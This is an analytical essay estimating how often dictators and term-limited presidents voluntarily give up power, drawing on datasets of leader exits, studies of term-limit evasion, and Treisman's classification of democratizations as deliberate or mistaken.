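Coups removed few of these rulers because those who are vulnerable to coups rarely last 20 years. Soldiers carried out about half of the roughly 500 forced removals since 1919 that Archigos describes in detail, and popular protest accounts for only 31. But Svolik found that the longer a dictator has ruled, the less likely his inner circle is to remove him. In the Soviet Union, colleagues pushed out Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Khrushchev after nine, while Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev, who ruled longest, both died in office.

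Death, protest and civil war ended the rule of 73 percent of the longtime personalist leaders. The other 27 percent includes any leaders removed by coup, foreign invasion, assassination or election defeat, so at most 27 percent gave up power voluntarily, and the true share could be zero.

The percentages also describe very few rulers, and the 27 percent is probably four men. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz do not give the number of exits in each group, but the percentages allow an estimate. The smallest group of personalists that produces 40, 20 and 13 percent after rounding has 15 members, with six deaths, three protests and two civil wars. The next smallest has 30. The figures for all longtime leaders fit a group of 29, which could not contain 30 personalists, but they also fit a group of 42, so 15 is likely but not certain.

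The article does not list them, but four departures fit the gap. Foreign occupation ended Saddam Hussein's rule in 2003. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election in 2016 after 22 years in power, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz call his resignation forced. Hastings Banda lost Malawi's election in 1994 after three decades in power. A coup removed Maaouya Ould Taya of Mauritania in 2005 after two decades. If these are the right names, none of the 15 gave up power voluntarily.

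The guess could be wrong, since it depends on how Kendall-Taylor and Frantz classified each ruler. But replacing one of the four guessed rulers with a better-known retirement would not change the result much. The American Foreign Policy Council lists Fidel Castro, Moi, dos Santos and Nazarbayev as retiring voluntarily, each after more than 20 years in power. The first section gave reasons to doubt each of these cases, and Nazarbayev is not among the exits counted here because he still held power behind the scenes when the data ended in 2019.

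A sample of longtime rulers also tends to miss leaders who intend to hand back power, because they usually do so early, as Obasanjo did in 1979 after about three years as Nigeria's military ruler. Suppose ten of 100 rulers give up power in their first decade and none does so later. A sample that requires 20 years in office would exclude all ten, and the share who gave up power would be zero. These figures are therefore a reasonable guide to what someone like Putin will do, but a poor guide to what someone who has just gained power will do.

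### Estimating a rare event

Counts of exits also omit rulers who are still in office. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) reported that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older and in declining health. A list of exits compiled at that time would have excluded all 55, even though all of them had so far kept power. Counting them as rulers who never gave up power would have been the opposite error, because some might still have stepped down.

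A yearly rate solves this problem because it divides exits by the total number of years that rulers spent in office, so a sitting ruler adds the years he has served but no exit. Geddes and colleagues' data contain 4,587 country-years of autocracy between 1946 and 2010, an average of about 71 autocracies at a time. At that average, the 35 years of Licht's list cover roughly 2,500 years of autocratic rule. About 24 rulers in that period resigned in favor of an heir without recorded severe pressure, a rate of about 1 percent per year. The figure is rough because it includes doubtful cases such as al-Bakr and leaves out anyone who handed power to an opponent.

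A yearly rate is not directly comparable to a share of leaders. Let v be the yearly chance that a ruler steps down voluntarily and o the yearly chance that he leaves in any other way. If both stay constant, the share of rulers who eventually step down is:

v / (v + o)

Suppose the rulers in two groups have the same 1 percent chance each year of giving up power voluntarily (v). The first group faces so many coups that its yearly chance of losing power in other ways (o) is 19 percent, so 5 percent of its rulers eventually step down. In the second group, which is much safer, o is 3 percent and 25 percent step down. The second group's share is five times as high because its rulers have more years in which to step down, even though they are no more willing to do so in any given year.

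Autocrats' risk of losing power varies widely by type of regime. Geddes and colleagues found that, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, 16 to 20 percent of leaders lost power each year in military dictatorships, depending on the data used, compared with about 5 percent in monarchies. On average, autocratic leaders lasted about seven years before losing power. At a rate of 1 percent a year, about 7 percent of leaders would step down in favor of an heir over seven years.

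Treating rulers who die in office as if they had dropped out of the study would make relinquishment look too common. Researchers studying political survival may do this because nobody can know how long those rulers would otherwise have lasted. If 1 percent of rulers step down each year and 3 percent die, about 18 percent will have stepped down within 30 years. Treating deaths as dropouts gives 26 percent, the share who would step down if nobody died. That calculation also assumes that rulers close to death are as willing to leave as healthy ones, and Fidel Castro's retirement because of illness is one reason to doubt it.

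Chance matters a great deal when the count is four or zero. If each ruler has probability p of giving up power, the chance that none of 15 rulers does so is:

(1 − p)^15

When p is 5 percent, this chance is 46 percent, so seeing no cases would be unremarkable. The chance falls to 5 percent when p reaches about 18 percent, so fifteen exits without a relinquishment are compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 18 percent. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of exits, gives an upper limit of 20 percent.

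The same approximation works for years, provided that the count includes only years in which an exit could have entered the sample. This excludes the first 20 years of each reign, because a ruler who left in year 12 would not be in this group. Personalist leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years and reached 65 ruled for an average of 36 years in total. If all 15 lasted about 16 years beyond the threshold, they served roughly 240 relevant years, and the upper limit on their rate of voluntary exit is 3/240, or a little over 1 percent per year. This is close to the rough rate of handovers to heirs, so the absence of voluntary exits among these 15 men does not prove that they were less willing to leave than other autocrats.

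These limits are still too narrow. They assume that each exit was independent, but the Arab Spring protests brought down four of the world's longest-serving autocrats in quick succession. They also don't account for coding mistakes, and with only 15 exits, recoding one would raise or lower the percentage by almost 7 points.

### Loose and strict rates

The loosest useful definition of giving up power counts every autocrat coded as leaving voluntarily. At most 18 percent of autocrats meet it under Svolik's codes. The share in the Council's list is similar, at 17 percent, but that list covers a different set of rulers and allows for less pressure than its label suggests.

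Applying the four tests for relinquishment to the Council's list left 8 of 107 rulers, including the doubtful cases of Surayud, Raúl Castro and Rawlings. Removing those three leaves 5 of 106, or just under 5 percent. (The denominator falls by only one, because Surayud, as a caretaker, should not be counted at all.)

| Rulers | Definition | Count | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
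| Autocrats, 1946–2008 | Resigned or chose not to run again | at most 118 of 643 | at most 18% | not applicable |
| The Council's list | Voluntary, as coded | 19 of 111 | 17% | 11–25% |
| The Council's list | Passed the four tests | 8 of 107 | 7% | 3–14% |
| The Council's list | Passed, without the three weak cases | 5 of 106 | 5% | 2–11% |
| Personalists, 20 years or more | Left after subtracting death, protest and civil war | probably 4 of 15 | 27% | 8–55% |
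| Personalists, 20 years or more | Relinquished power, judging by likely names | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–18% |

The intervals show how much each rate could have varied by chance alone if similar rulers had faced similar circumstances again. For autocrats in general, a reasonable range is from about 5 percent under a strict definition to 18 percent under a loose one. The strict figure could be somewhat low because the denominator still includes rulers whom colleagues could have removed.

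For personalist leaders who had already ruled for 20 years, the best guess is lower. The 27 percent often left over in such tables is an upper bound on the share who gave up power under a loose definition, and probably none of those leaders would meet a strict one. But with so few exits, a true rate of 5 or 10 percent is still quite possible.

Much of the gap between 5 and 18 percent comes from differences in definition. More data would narrow the intervals but would not resolve those differences. To reduce the gap, someone would have to read the case notes on every apparent resignation and judge whether the ruler could have stayed and whether he actually gave up power.

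## Leaders who reach a legal limit on their time in office

Presidential term limits reduce the need to judge resignations one by one. A constitution that allows two five-year terms fixes the date when a president must leave. Anyone can list the presidents who reached that date, including obscure ones, and check who left. A president who wants to stay usually has to do something visible, such as changing the constitution, so there is less need to guess what he wanted.

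Leaving on time shows restraint at most, not relinquishment, since the leader may never have had the option of staying. Many leaders also never reach the limit. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) combines the texts of constitutions with the Archigos data and finds 644 heads of state since 1875 who were subject to a limit. Of these, 292 left early, about a third of them through coups or other irregular exits. The other 352 reached the limit and had to decide whether to try to stay.

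### How many try to stay

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed recent count in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*. They found 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term ran out. For each country, they used news reports and scholarly work to establish whether the president had tried to stay, how, and with what result. They ignored jokes and idle remarks but counted informal proposals if the president had taken concrete steps and the public had reacted strongly.

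By this standard there were 60 attempts, or 26 percent of the 234 occasions. (Versteeg and colleagues round this up to "about one-third" in their text, while the legal scholars Dixon and Landau, citing the same data, give roughly 25 percent.) Six of the 60 attempts would have helped a past or future president rather than the one in office. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reached their limit tried to stay.

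None of them simply ignored the constitution. They used five main methods:

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the old president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Paul Kagame's amendment in Rwanda shows how easy the first method can be for a dominant president. In 2015, 3.6 million of the country's roughly six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let him run again. Parliament agreed by an overwhelming majority, and 98.9 percent of voters approved the change in a referendum. Kagame announced that he would accept another term only after the referendum. The amendment introduced a limit of two five-year terms for later presidents, but it did not count Kagame's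 earlier years, so he could remain in office until 2034. Yoweri Museveni of Uganda had his country's term limit removed in 2005. He would still have been too old to run in 2021, so he had the age limit removed in 2017.

Presidents did not try to stay past the limit on 174 of 234 occasions, or about three-quarters. On another 20 they tried and failed, so the limit held on 194 occasions, or 83 percent. The first rate is the better measure of restraint, because a president whom protesters forced to drop his plans was not showing restraint.

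The political scientist Kristin McKie found a similar rate among 221 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who reached the end of their terms after many countries adopted or restored limits in the late twentieth century. Thirty percent tried to get around the limit, according to the abstract reproduced in *Abolishing Term Limits* (2019), a blog post about her article. An earlier version, *Comparative Continuismo*, covered 207 presidents and found the same rate. Her rate is probably a little higher than the one from Versteeg and colleagues because their global sample includes more of the strong democracies where few presidents try to get around limits.

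### Why attempts fail

Fifteen of the 40 attempts to amend a constitution failed, and in 12 of those the president met unexpected resistance. In Paraguay in 2017, opponents of an amendment that would have allowed President Horacio Cartes to run again stormed Congress and set it on fire. Police shot and killed one protester. According to the Inter-American Dialogue's *Debating Term Limits and Presidential Reelection in Latin America* (2017), Cartes then announced he would not run, which effectively ended the effort. In Zambia, Frederick Chiluba dropped his amendment the day before it was due in parliament because he realized it might lose.

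Courts did much less to stop leaders from staying. Versteeg and colleagues found only one national court that had succeeded, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop a president and failed. In 30 percent of the successful attempts to stay, judges helped the president. Gedan's *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* describes how courts in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua weakened limits by arguing that they violate a politician's human right to run for office.

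McKie's explanation starts at an earlier stage, when legislators and judges have to approve the change to the limit. She found that trends in electoral competition best predicted the outcome. Presidents abolished the limit where elections were uncompetitive, extended it by a single term where they were somewhat more competitive, and failed to change it where they were competitive.

She suggests two reasons. Legislators from the ruling party may want a limit because the next president could come from the opposition, and they would not want him to stay forever. They lose that reason if their party seems certain to keep winning. A dominant party can also punish disobedience by campaigning against disloyal legislators or dismissing judges.

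Competition may not be the original cause, however. A president who plans to stay has good reason to weaken his rivals first, which makes elections less competitive by the time he asks for another term. GIGA (2020), a research institute in Hamburg, says that abolishing term limits is usually the last step in a series of attacks on institutions. In such cases, McKie's measure partly reflects the president's earlier attacks.

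McKie also differs from Versteeg and colleagues on how badly the presidents who failed had misjudged their chances. Versteeg and colleagues stress that authoritarian presidents easily overestimate their popularity. McKie found that failed attempts were borderline cases. Elections were less competitive there than where nobody tried, but more competitive than where presidents succeeded. Both can be right, since a small misjudgment is enough to ruin a borderline attempt. McKie's finding also suggests that most presidents with no chance knew it and did not try.

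A third of the attempts to stay in office since 2000 failed, but Ginsburg and colleagues found that only 18 of the 89 leaders who had tried since 1875, or 20 percent, had failed. Part of the gap comes from the methods leaders chose. Amendments fail more often than other methods in both studies, and they make up two-thirds of the recent attempts but only 45 percent of the longer record. If they made up two-thirds of the longer record too, its failure rate would be about 23 percent.

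Different definitions explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. In four of the 20 recent failures, a president picked a successor but could not control him. The longer study does not fully capture attempts of this kind. Excluding them, the recent failure rate is 30 percent.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from record-keeping. A president who stayed four years too long in 1890 appears in any list of rulers, while one who sounded out his allies about staying and then gave up may have left no trace. Ginsburg and colleagues acknowledge that unrealized attempts are hard to find in a sample as large as theirs. If they missed some, the share of leaders who tried and the share of attempts that failed were both higher than they reported. People may also have become better at resisting, but these two datasets cannot show whether they have.

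### Latin America since 1850

Latin America is the best place to look for a longer pattern because its constitutions have almost always limited presidents' terms. Elkins (2021), in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, counted 41 leaders there who stayed longer than was allowed by the constitution in force when they took office. Thirteen had changed the limit by amending or replacing the constitution. Another 14 had introduced a new constitution with the same limit, and probably claimed that this restarted the count of their years in office. The remaining 14 stayed without any change to the written constitution that would explain it. Presidents since 2000 have made more effort to appear to follow the law.

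Some of these leaders had strongly opposed reelection. Gerardo Machado campaigned for the presidency of Cuba in 1924 on a promise to serve one term, and in 1927 he said that accepting another would dishonor him. The next year, after a constitutional revision of doubtful legality, he took a second term of six years instead of four. His opponents drove him out in 1933.

Elkins argues that each evasion makes the next one easier, because citizens come to know and respect a constitution over decades, and a president who replaces it to stay in office leaves his successors a weaker one. In a worldwide sample of 1,898 leaders, those who overstayed had about four times the odds of having presided over a new constitution, after adjusting for years in office. That result is partly circular, because writing a new constitution is one way to overstay. Stopping an evasion can also make later ones harder.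 In Costa Rica, mass protests stopped a president from overstaying in 1889, and Ginsburg and colleagues found only one leader who had overstayed since, by amending the constitution.

Mexico, Cuba and the Dominican Republic are the only countries in Elkins's data with no overstays. Mexico has kept its one-term limit since 1917. But Rafael Trujillo dominated the Dominican Republic for 30 years under constitutions he had commissioned, none of which limited his terms, and Fidel Castro had no term limit for most of his rule in Cuba. Neither therefore counts as having broken a limit, though they were two of the region's most powerful rulers.

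### Elected leaders who weaken democracy

Some leaders win a fair election and then begin removing the checks on their own power. They are useful to study because many of them reach a term limit or an election while still moving toward unchecked power. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) identifies 27 such cases in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader had left office without turning the country into a full autocracy, and 15 of the 20 successors stopped the damage or began to reverse it.

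Six of the 20 leaders lost elections. The latest was Viktor Orbán, whom Hungarian voters removed in April 2026 after 16 years in power. The other five led Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia. Another six leaders left because of term limits, including Vladimir Voronin of Moldova and Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico. In South Africa, the governing party forced Jacob Zuma to resign, and Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine abandoned the presidency after weeks of protest. None of the 20 left office through impeachment.

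Corrales and Stokes see these results as more hopeful than many people expect. That is true for voters, but the results are less encouraging about leaders. Only the six term-limit cases could involve a leader who chose to go, and at least some of those leaders had other reasons to leave. López Obrador handed over to a colleague he had picked. Rafael Correa's party in Ecuador feared he would lead it to defeat and encouraged him to step aside in 2017.

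Nicaragua and Venezuela were the only two countries in this group where leaders completed the change to autocracy. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez lost a referendum on abolishing term limits in 2007, won a second one in 2009, and died in office. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, ruled until the United States removed him. Two countries are far too few to calculate a rate, but their leaders came closer to unchecked power than any others in the group, and none of them left voluntarily.

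Other researchers count self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally takes more power or more time in office. Their totals depend on whether they mean taking power or extending time in office. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), defines an "autocoup" as a leader extending his term by extra-constitutional means, and lists 83 between 1945 and 2023, 64 of them successful.

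After South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, Asia Times published a separate count of 46 self-coups since 1945. It covers only leaders who came to power in democratic elections and leaves out extensions that a legislature and courts approved. It includes Yoon, although he was not trying to outstay his term. The two totals partly overlap, so adding them would count some cases twice. Neither source counts the leaders who could have attempted a self-coup but did not, so neither total can show how common restraint is.

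### Evasions and departures in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, El Salvador's legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, abolished the limit on reelection and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six. The country's top court had already let him run for a second consecutive term in 2024. Faure Gnassingbé, president of Togo since 2005, moved in May 2025 to a new, more powerful post with no term limit, and the presidency became ceremonial. Alassane Ouattara won a fourth term in Ivory Coast in October 2025, having argued that the 2016 constitution had reset his term count.

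Many presidents left office when they reached their limit. Nana Akufo-Addo of Ghana and Filipe Nyusi of Mozambique both stepped down in January 2025 after two terms. Luis Lacalle Pou of Uruguay followed in March, Andrzej Duda of Poland in August, and Gabriel Boric of Chile in March 2026. Few people outside these countries noticed, whereas a president who breaks a limit makes news around the world. Neither this list nor the list of presidents who broke limits is complete, so comparing their lengths would not show how often presidents comply.

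Donald Trump's case does not yet belong on either list, despite talk of a third term. Mulholland, a legal writer, cites Trump's own statements and his company's "Trump 2028" merchandise as reasons for the renewed debate. Under the rules Versteeg and colleagues used, his case could not be included in the data until his term expires in January 2029, and it would count as an attempt only if he had taken real steps to stay.

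### Why 70 percent is not the rate for unchecked rulers

Most of the presidents in McKie's study faced voters, rival parties and ambitious colleagues, any of whom might have stopped them from staying, so the study doesn't show that 70 percent of powerful leaders give up power when the time comes. Leaders who faced fewer checks broke the limit about three times as often. Ginsburg and colleagues found that 15 of 160 leaders (9 percent) who had taken office in democracies overstayed, compared with 56 of 192 (29 percent) in other regimes.

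In undemocratic regimes, 71 percent of leaders did not overstay, but many of them were not really in charge, so the figure is weaker evidence of restraint among autocrats than it looks. In the decades before 1913, Venezuela's strongmen sometimes governed through puppet presidents who left on time, and each of those puppets counts as a leader who obeyed the limit. Trujillo's handover to his vice president in 1938 looks like compliance in the same way.

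Eleven presidents from the same party held office in Mexico between 1938 and 2000. They had great power, and they left when their terms ended. But the party had an interest in enforcing the term limit, since every departure opened the presidency to someone else. A president who tried to stay would have had to defeat his own colleagues, so the Mexican record is better evidence that a strong party can enforce a term limit than that an unchecked president will obey one.

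An overall rate can also hide a very low one. Suppose that 80 percent of presidents face serious opposition and 85 percent of those comply, while only 10 percent of the rest do. The overall compliance rate is:

(0.80 × 0.85) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.70

These numbers are invented, but they match McKie's total exactly, and the unchecked presidents in the example almost always stay past their limit. Without separate data on unchecked presidents, we cannot tell from the 70 percent whether they behave as in this example or comply as often as other presidents.

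Some presidents complied with their limit only because they expected any attempt to stay to fail. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay past his limit but had not tried because he knew it would never work. Versteeg and colleagues rightly count him among those who complied, since he made no attempt to stay. His admission also settles the doubt about whether he belongs on the Council's list of voluntary retirements. He does not, because he could not have stayed and so did not give up power.

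Removing the legal barrier would not have kept every president in office either. GIGA cites a study of 2,230 contested presidential elections between 1788 and 2008, in which incumbents who ran won about 70 percent of the time. The match with McKie's figure is a coincidence. Presidents who expect to lose often do not run, so those who retired might have won less often if they had run. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade persuaded the constitutional council to let him seek a third term in 2012, but he lost the election.

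The best candidates for real restraint are presidents who declined when their supporters offered them more time in office. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was extremely popular when allies proposed a third consecutive term for him in Brazil, but he dismissed the idea. He might have failed even if he had tried, because a constitutional amendment needed a three-fifths majority in two separate votes in each house of Congress. In December 2007, his government had fallen four votes short of that majority in the Senate when it tried to renew a tax.

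Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania faced fewer obstacles to staying in office. He had led two coups before winning the presidency, and members of his party petitioned to remove the limit. He stepped aside in 2019 in favor of an old ally, Mohamed Ould Ghazouani. The authorities prosecuted Abdel Aziz for corruption during Ghazouani's presidency, and in May 2025 an appeals court increased his prison sentence to 15 years. His case may well have made other presidents near the end of their terms warier of stepping down.

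## How often rulers chose to share power

When a president leaves on time, the system he ran usually doesn't change. Abdel Aziz gave up his office in Mauritania, but his allies went on governing. A ruler gives up much more when he lets opponents compete for power on fair terms, and he can do that without resigning. Political scientists call this democratization. In several of their best-known theories, rulers choose to democratize because they expect to gain from it, for example by preventing a revolution.

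In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) checked those theories against every democratization between 1800 and 2015. He judged that 23 percent were deliberate and that 74 percent followed at least one mistake by rulers, nearly all of whom were trying to keep power. In the other 3 percent, the ruler lost power without making a clear mistake.

### How Treisman classified 270 episodes

Researchers disagree about what counts as democratization, so Treisman used eight definitions and averaged the results. Two require only a large move toward democracy, such as a rise of six points within three years on the 21-point Polity scale. Three require a country to cross a threshold. Under one of these, elections must be free and competitive, the government must answer to voters or an elected parliament, and at least half of all men must be able to vote. The last three require both a large move and crossing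 a threshold.

The eight definitions produced 316 candidates. Treisman dropped 46 that matched no actual reform. In Chile in 1909, for example, only literate men could vote, and the country crossed a threshold because more men had learned to read. That left 270 candidates.

He then wrote a summary of each episode, using more than 2,000 sources, including memoirs, diaries and diplomatic cables. On a five-point scale, he rated how well the evidence fitted each of five theories of deliberate choice and each of ten kinds of mistake. He counted a theory or a mistake only if it "probably" or "very probably" applied.

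Treisman defines a mistake as a choice with a lower expected payoff than another the ruler could have made. In a later article for the magazine Asterisk, he gives the example of a ruler with two options, one with a 20 percent chance of saving his regime and the other with a 10 percent chance. Choosing the 10 percent option is generally a mistake, but choosing the 20 percent option is not, even though the regime will probably fall. These are the real odds, not the ruler's own estimates, so a ruler who chooses the worse option because of bad information has made a mistake even if he reasoned perfectly. Knowingly accepting worse odds to avoid bloodshed does not count as a mistake.

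| Path | Rule | Average | Range across definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Leader still in place when reforms were announced, no probable mistake | 23% | 14–31% |
| Unintended but unavoidable | Leader already replaced, no probable mistake | 3% | 1–6% |
| By mistake | At least one probable mistake | 74% | 67–85% |

The most common mistake was alienating the army or security forces, which contributed to 26 percent of democratizations. Badly handled votes and violence that backfired each contributed to 22 percent. Some rulers refused even tiny concessions. In 1848 the French politician Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe to extend the vote from about 0.5 to 0.8 percent of the population. The king refused and soon fled to England in disguise.

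Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020) covers Greece in 1974. The head of the military junta, Dimitrios Ioannidis, backed a coup in Cyprus that provoked a Turkish invasion, then ordered an attack on Turkey so far beyond Greece's means that his colleagues mutinied. Treisman rated both decisions as "very probably" mistakes that contributed to democracy. He rated the junta's killing of student protesters in 1973 only a "maybe", because it immediately brought a harder-line officer to power.

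To test his judgments, Treisman had a research assistant classify 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources without seeing his conclusions. Each of them found 12 democratizations by mistake, and they agreed on whether an episode was a mistake 86 percent of the time. This supports the finding that mistakes were common, but it does little to confirm the share that were deliberate, because Treisman found only one deliberate case among the 14 and the assistant found two.

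Hindsight is a more serious worry. Anyone who knows that a regime fell can look for the error that brought it down, and will usually find one. Treisman guarded against this by counting something as a mistake only if there was a feasible alternative. He rejected about 7 percent of possible mistakes because the alternative would have required changing too much earlier history. He also argues that hindsight can hide mistakes by making whatever happened seem inevitable. He found two or more mistakes in half of all episodes, so many episodes would stay in the same category even if he were wrong about one mistake.

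The rules also make "deliberate" a leftover category. A case can count as deliberate without evidence that the ruler wanted reform, provided he was still in place and had made no visible error. A mistake anywhere in the chain of events excludes a case, even if a later ruler chose reform willingly. Francisco Franco of Spain picked Juan Carlos as his successor, expecting him to preserve the dictatorship, but Juan Carlos and his prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, dismantled it. Treisman counts Spain as a democratization by mistake because Franco misjudged his heir. But Juan Carlos inherited great power and gave most of it up, which is closer to relinquishment than many of the deliberate cases are likely to be.

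### Denmark, Chile and the Soviet Union

Frederick VII of Denmark is Treisman's example of a ruler who consciously chose reform. He inherited an absolute monarchy in January 1848 and accepted a constitutional one that March. However, revolutions were spreading across Europe that spring, and a large crowd had marched to his palace in Copenhagen to demand a constitution. He may have been willing to agree, but it is hard to know how long he could have refused.

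Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since 1973, did not intend to give up power when he held a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should stay for another eight years. His team had watched Ferdinand Marcos disgrace himself with a fraudulent election in the Philippines two years earlier, and they decided that their best defense was to make fraud impossible. Pinochet was certain he would win. When he lost, according to other members of the junta, he demanded a state of emergency and they refused. He left the presidency in 1990 after negotiating protections for the military, so the dates alone could make it look as if he had chosen to respect the vote.

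Mikhail Gorbachev is harder to classify. According to his memoirs, he wanted a humane socialism led by a reinvigorated Communist Party, within the Soviet Union's existing borders. His reforms created conflicts he could not manage, and in 2011 he listed five mistakes when an interviewer asked about them. Treisman puts him among rulers who slid down a "slippery slope", making concessions that were meant to strengthen the regime but weakened it. But Gorbachev began sharing power before anyone forced him to. If he valued reform more than his own survival in office, his choices were not mistakes by Treisman's definition. How to classify him depends on how much power he was prepared to lose, which he may not have known himself.

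Rulers can also slide down such a slope without misjudging anything, according to Skigin and Pérez-Liñán (2025), in *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions*. In their model, a ruler grants the opposition some seats in the legislature to prevent a revolt. Let e be the share of seats the opposition would win in a free election, m the cost to it of revolting, and r the cost to the ruler of repression, all measured in seats. The opposition revolts if it can gain more that way than the ruler offers, so the smallest offer that keeps the peace is e − m. Holding on therefore costs the ruler r + (e − m), while a free election costs him e. He prefers the election when:

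e < r + (e − m), or m < r

Suppose e is 60 percent and r is 30 percent. If the opposition would lose 40 by revolting, the ruler can offer it 20 percent of the seats. He then loses 50 in total by holding on, which is less than 60, so he stays. If the opposition would lose only 20 by revolting, he has to offer 40 percent and loses 70 by holding on, so he does better by allowing a free election. Both decisions were correct when he made them. Skigin and Pérez-Liñán tested the theory on 584 country-years of dictatorship in Latin America between 1945 and 2010, and found that dictatorships with more parties in the legislature were more likely to democratize.

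If they are right, some of the rulers Treisman describes as blundering were making sensible decisions as their position worsened. This would probably change his totals only modestly, because ill-judged concessions contributed to about 10 percent of democratizations. Reclassifying all of those cases would raise the deliberate share from 23 to at most 33 percent. The ruler in this model concedes seats only because the opposition can revolt, so he does not hold unchecked power.

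### Why "deliberate" does not mean free

In about two-thirds of the deliberate cases, none of the five theories fitted the evidence. Treisman writes that these leaders acted for other reasons, including foreign occupation and international pressure. A government that holds elections because a foreign army or a vital ally insists acts deliberately, but it does not give up power it could have kept.

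The cases that do fit a theory are not much freer. The theory that fitted most often, in 16 percent of all democratizations, describes a compromise between groups that had fought for years without either side winning. Rulers in that position probably could not have kept full power. Three other theories fitted about 5 percent each: preventing a revolution, persuading citizens to fight in a war, and winning new voters in order to beat a rival party. The last, that rulers wanted to reduce patronage, fitted about 2 percent. (Some of these cases also involved mistakes. Democratizations that fitted a theory and involved no mistake make up only 6 to 15 percent of the total, depending on the definition.)

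So a few rulers may have shared power even though they faced little pressure. Bhutan's monarchy, which introduced elections in 2008, is probably the best candidate. Treisman's article does not divide the remaining deliberate cases by cause, so it gives no count of such rulers. They probably make up far less than 23 percent of the total.

### Ruling parties that expected to win

The main argument that rulers often do choose democracy is about strong ruling parties. Slater and Wong (2012) point out that a military government has to leave office when it democratizes, while a ruling party can hold free elections and stay in power by winning them, though it is no longer certain to win.

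They argue that a party is most likely to take this risk under three conditions. It must be well ahead of its opponents, usually because it has run an effective state through decades of economic growth. It must receive a clear warning that its strength has peaked, such as a disappointing election, an economic crisis, large protests or pressure from a foreign patron. And its leader must conclude that reform would keep it in power longer than repression would. A party that waits too long may no longer be able to win.

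Slater and Wong's main cases are Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, began reforms after its electoral dominance started to slip in the early 1980s, and it kept the presidency until 2000. In South Korea, Roh Tae-woo accepted direct presidential elections in 1987 and won the first one. Indonesia's Golkar lost the free elections that President B. J. Habibie allowed in 1999, but it joined the coalition governments that followed. Slater and Wong admit that Indonesia is their most controversial example, because Golkar was tied to Suharto, a discredited dictator who had fallen in 1998.

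Riedl, Slater, Wong and Ziblatt later extended the argument to nineteenth-century Europe and Ghana. Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022) also cites Ghana, where Jerry Rawlings went from unelected dictator to freely elected president.

Some broader evidence supports the theory. *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (2011), which covers 108 countries between 1946 and 2002, found that authoritarian parties make democratization more likely because they help protect the old elite's interests afterward. But a strong party is not enough. In *The Strength to Concede* (2013), Slater and Wong named Singapore, Malaysia and China as places where ruling parties could have democratized and thrived but had not done so. They thought Singapore's party was ideally placed to democratize after a mild setback in 2011, but it has won every general election since without democratizing.

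Treisman accepts that a party makes no mistake if it democratizes because it expects to dominate. But he reads two of the main cases differently, listing Lee Teng-hui, who became Taiwan's president in 1988, and Habibie among leaders whom regime insiders trusted to protect the system and who then weakened it. Lee so angered party veterans that they expelled him after his term, and Habibie's reforms undermined the Golkar bosses and generals. Treisman considers South Korea a probable example of reform to prevent a revolution.

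Part of this disagreement is about whose choice counts. Slater and Wong look at the leader's calculation and do not claim that most party members wanted reform. Treisman also counts errors by the insiders who chose the leader. The leader's own decision matters more to the question of whether powerful people give up power, which makes Lee and Habibie look better than Treisman's label suggests. However, Treisman's results were much the same when he counted only mistakes in which the leader himself took part.

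Even on Slater and Wong's account, these leaders meant to stay in power, and expected to, when they gave other people a real chance to remove them. That was still a substantial concession, and it is why the Kuomintang had to hand over the presidency when it lost in 2000. But making such a concession and expecting to stay in power depends on having a party that can win elections. Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022) describes political scientist Michael Miller's argument that democratization is most likely when it will shift power the least, because leaders are already weak or expect to be strong afterward. If Miller is right, democratization is least likely under rulers with the most to lose, such as those with unchecked power and no prospect of winning an election.

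### From democratizations to dictators

Treisman's 23 percent is a share of democratizations, so it doesn't measure how often dictators chose to share power. He studied only countries that democratized, which leaves out dictators who kept full control until they died. Suppose 100 dictatorships democratized, 23 of them deliberately. If there were 300 dictatorships in all, about 8 percent chose democracy. If there were 1,000, about 2 percent did. In *Episodes of liberalization in autocracies*, Wilson, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2022) propose a different unit, the period in which an autocracy begins to loosen its controls. That would include reforms that stalled, but not rulers who never began any.

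A rough estimate is possible by adding the finding of Geddes and colleagues that fewer than a quarter of dictators' ousters led to democracy. If 23 percent of those democratizations were deliberate, the share of ousters in which rulers chose democracy is:

0.25 × 0.23 = 0.0575

That is just under 6 percent. But the multiplication is not valid, because 23 percent is not the deliberate share of the ousters Geddes and colleagues counted. Their data begin in 1946 and leave out very small countries, while Treisman's episodes begin in 1800 and include them. Geddes and colleagues also count leaders who lost power, whereas a ruler who democratizes deliberately may stay in office for years.

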